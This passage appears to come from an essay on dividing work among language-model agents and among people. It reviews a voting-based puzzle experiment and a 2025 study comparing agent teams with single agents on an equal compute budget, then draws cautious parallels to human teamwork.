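Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, and they leave open how to automatically find good ways to divide a task. The experiment therefore shows that many unreliable workers can carry out a known procedure with great accuracy, though none of them sees all of it. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who doubted that such workers could invent a procedure and understand what it was for.

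People could use the same kind of voting on repetitive work. But Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle partly because a language model becomes less reliable as the record of its earlier moves gets longer. A person can look at the pegs and doesn't need to remember earlier moves. Making one move a second without a break, she would finish in about 12 days if she could stay accurate. Meyerson and colleagues also advise against giving agents jobs modelled on human ones, and prefer tiny tasks that suit machines. Their success is therefore a poor guide to how finely a manager should divide work among people.

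### Teams of models with equal budgets

Most teams of language models look more like ordinary teams, with several agents working on larger parts of a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared such teams with single agents in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The six sets of tasks included financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. In some teams the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

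The single agents and the teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. This is the closest equivalent to comparing people on equal person-hours.

On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. If the single agent solved 30 tasks in 100, the team would solve about 54. On web browsing, where agents could search in different directions, teams whose agents talked to each other scored 9.2 per cent higher. But on the planning tasks, where each action affects what is possible later, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent.

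Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the fixed budget. Each agent in a team gets only part of it and uses some of that part for messages. A single agent keeps the whole history in one place, while a team has to compress it into summaries. Teams also did worse on tasks that involved many tools, and adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. An agent already good at a job has less to gain from help, but coordination still uses part of the budget.

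By the researchers' measure, agents who worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work before combining it. The coordinator needed to know enough about the whole job to do this checking, so the best results on financial analysis are evidence for supervised teamwork but provide little evidence about HCH.

The contrast between divisible and sequential work is based on only six sets of tasks, which also differed in other ways. The researchers' statistical model accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, but it identified the best team structure in 87 per cent of cases not used to build it.

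Human teams probably face the same trade-off, since people also lose time to messages and cannot work in parallel on steps that have to happen in order. The gains and losses are unlikely to be the same size as for language models, though. People cannot split their attention into exact budgets, and they can use what they know of the whole project to ask a colleague what an unclear message meant. They can also spend years learning different trades, so a human team could outperform one person for the same total person-hours. Dividing a budget among similar language models does not test that advantage.
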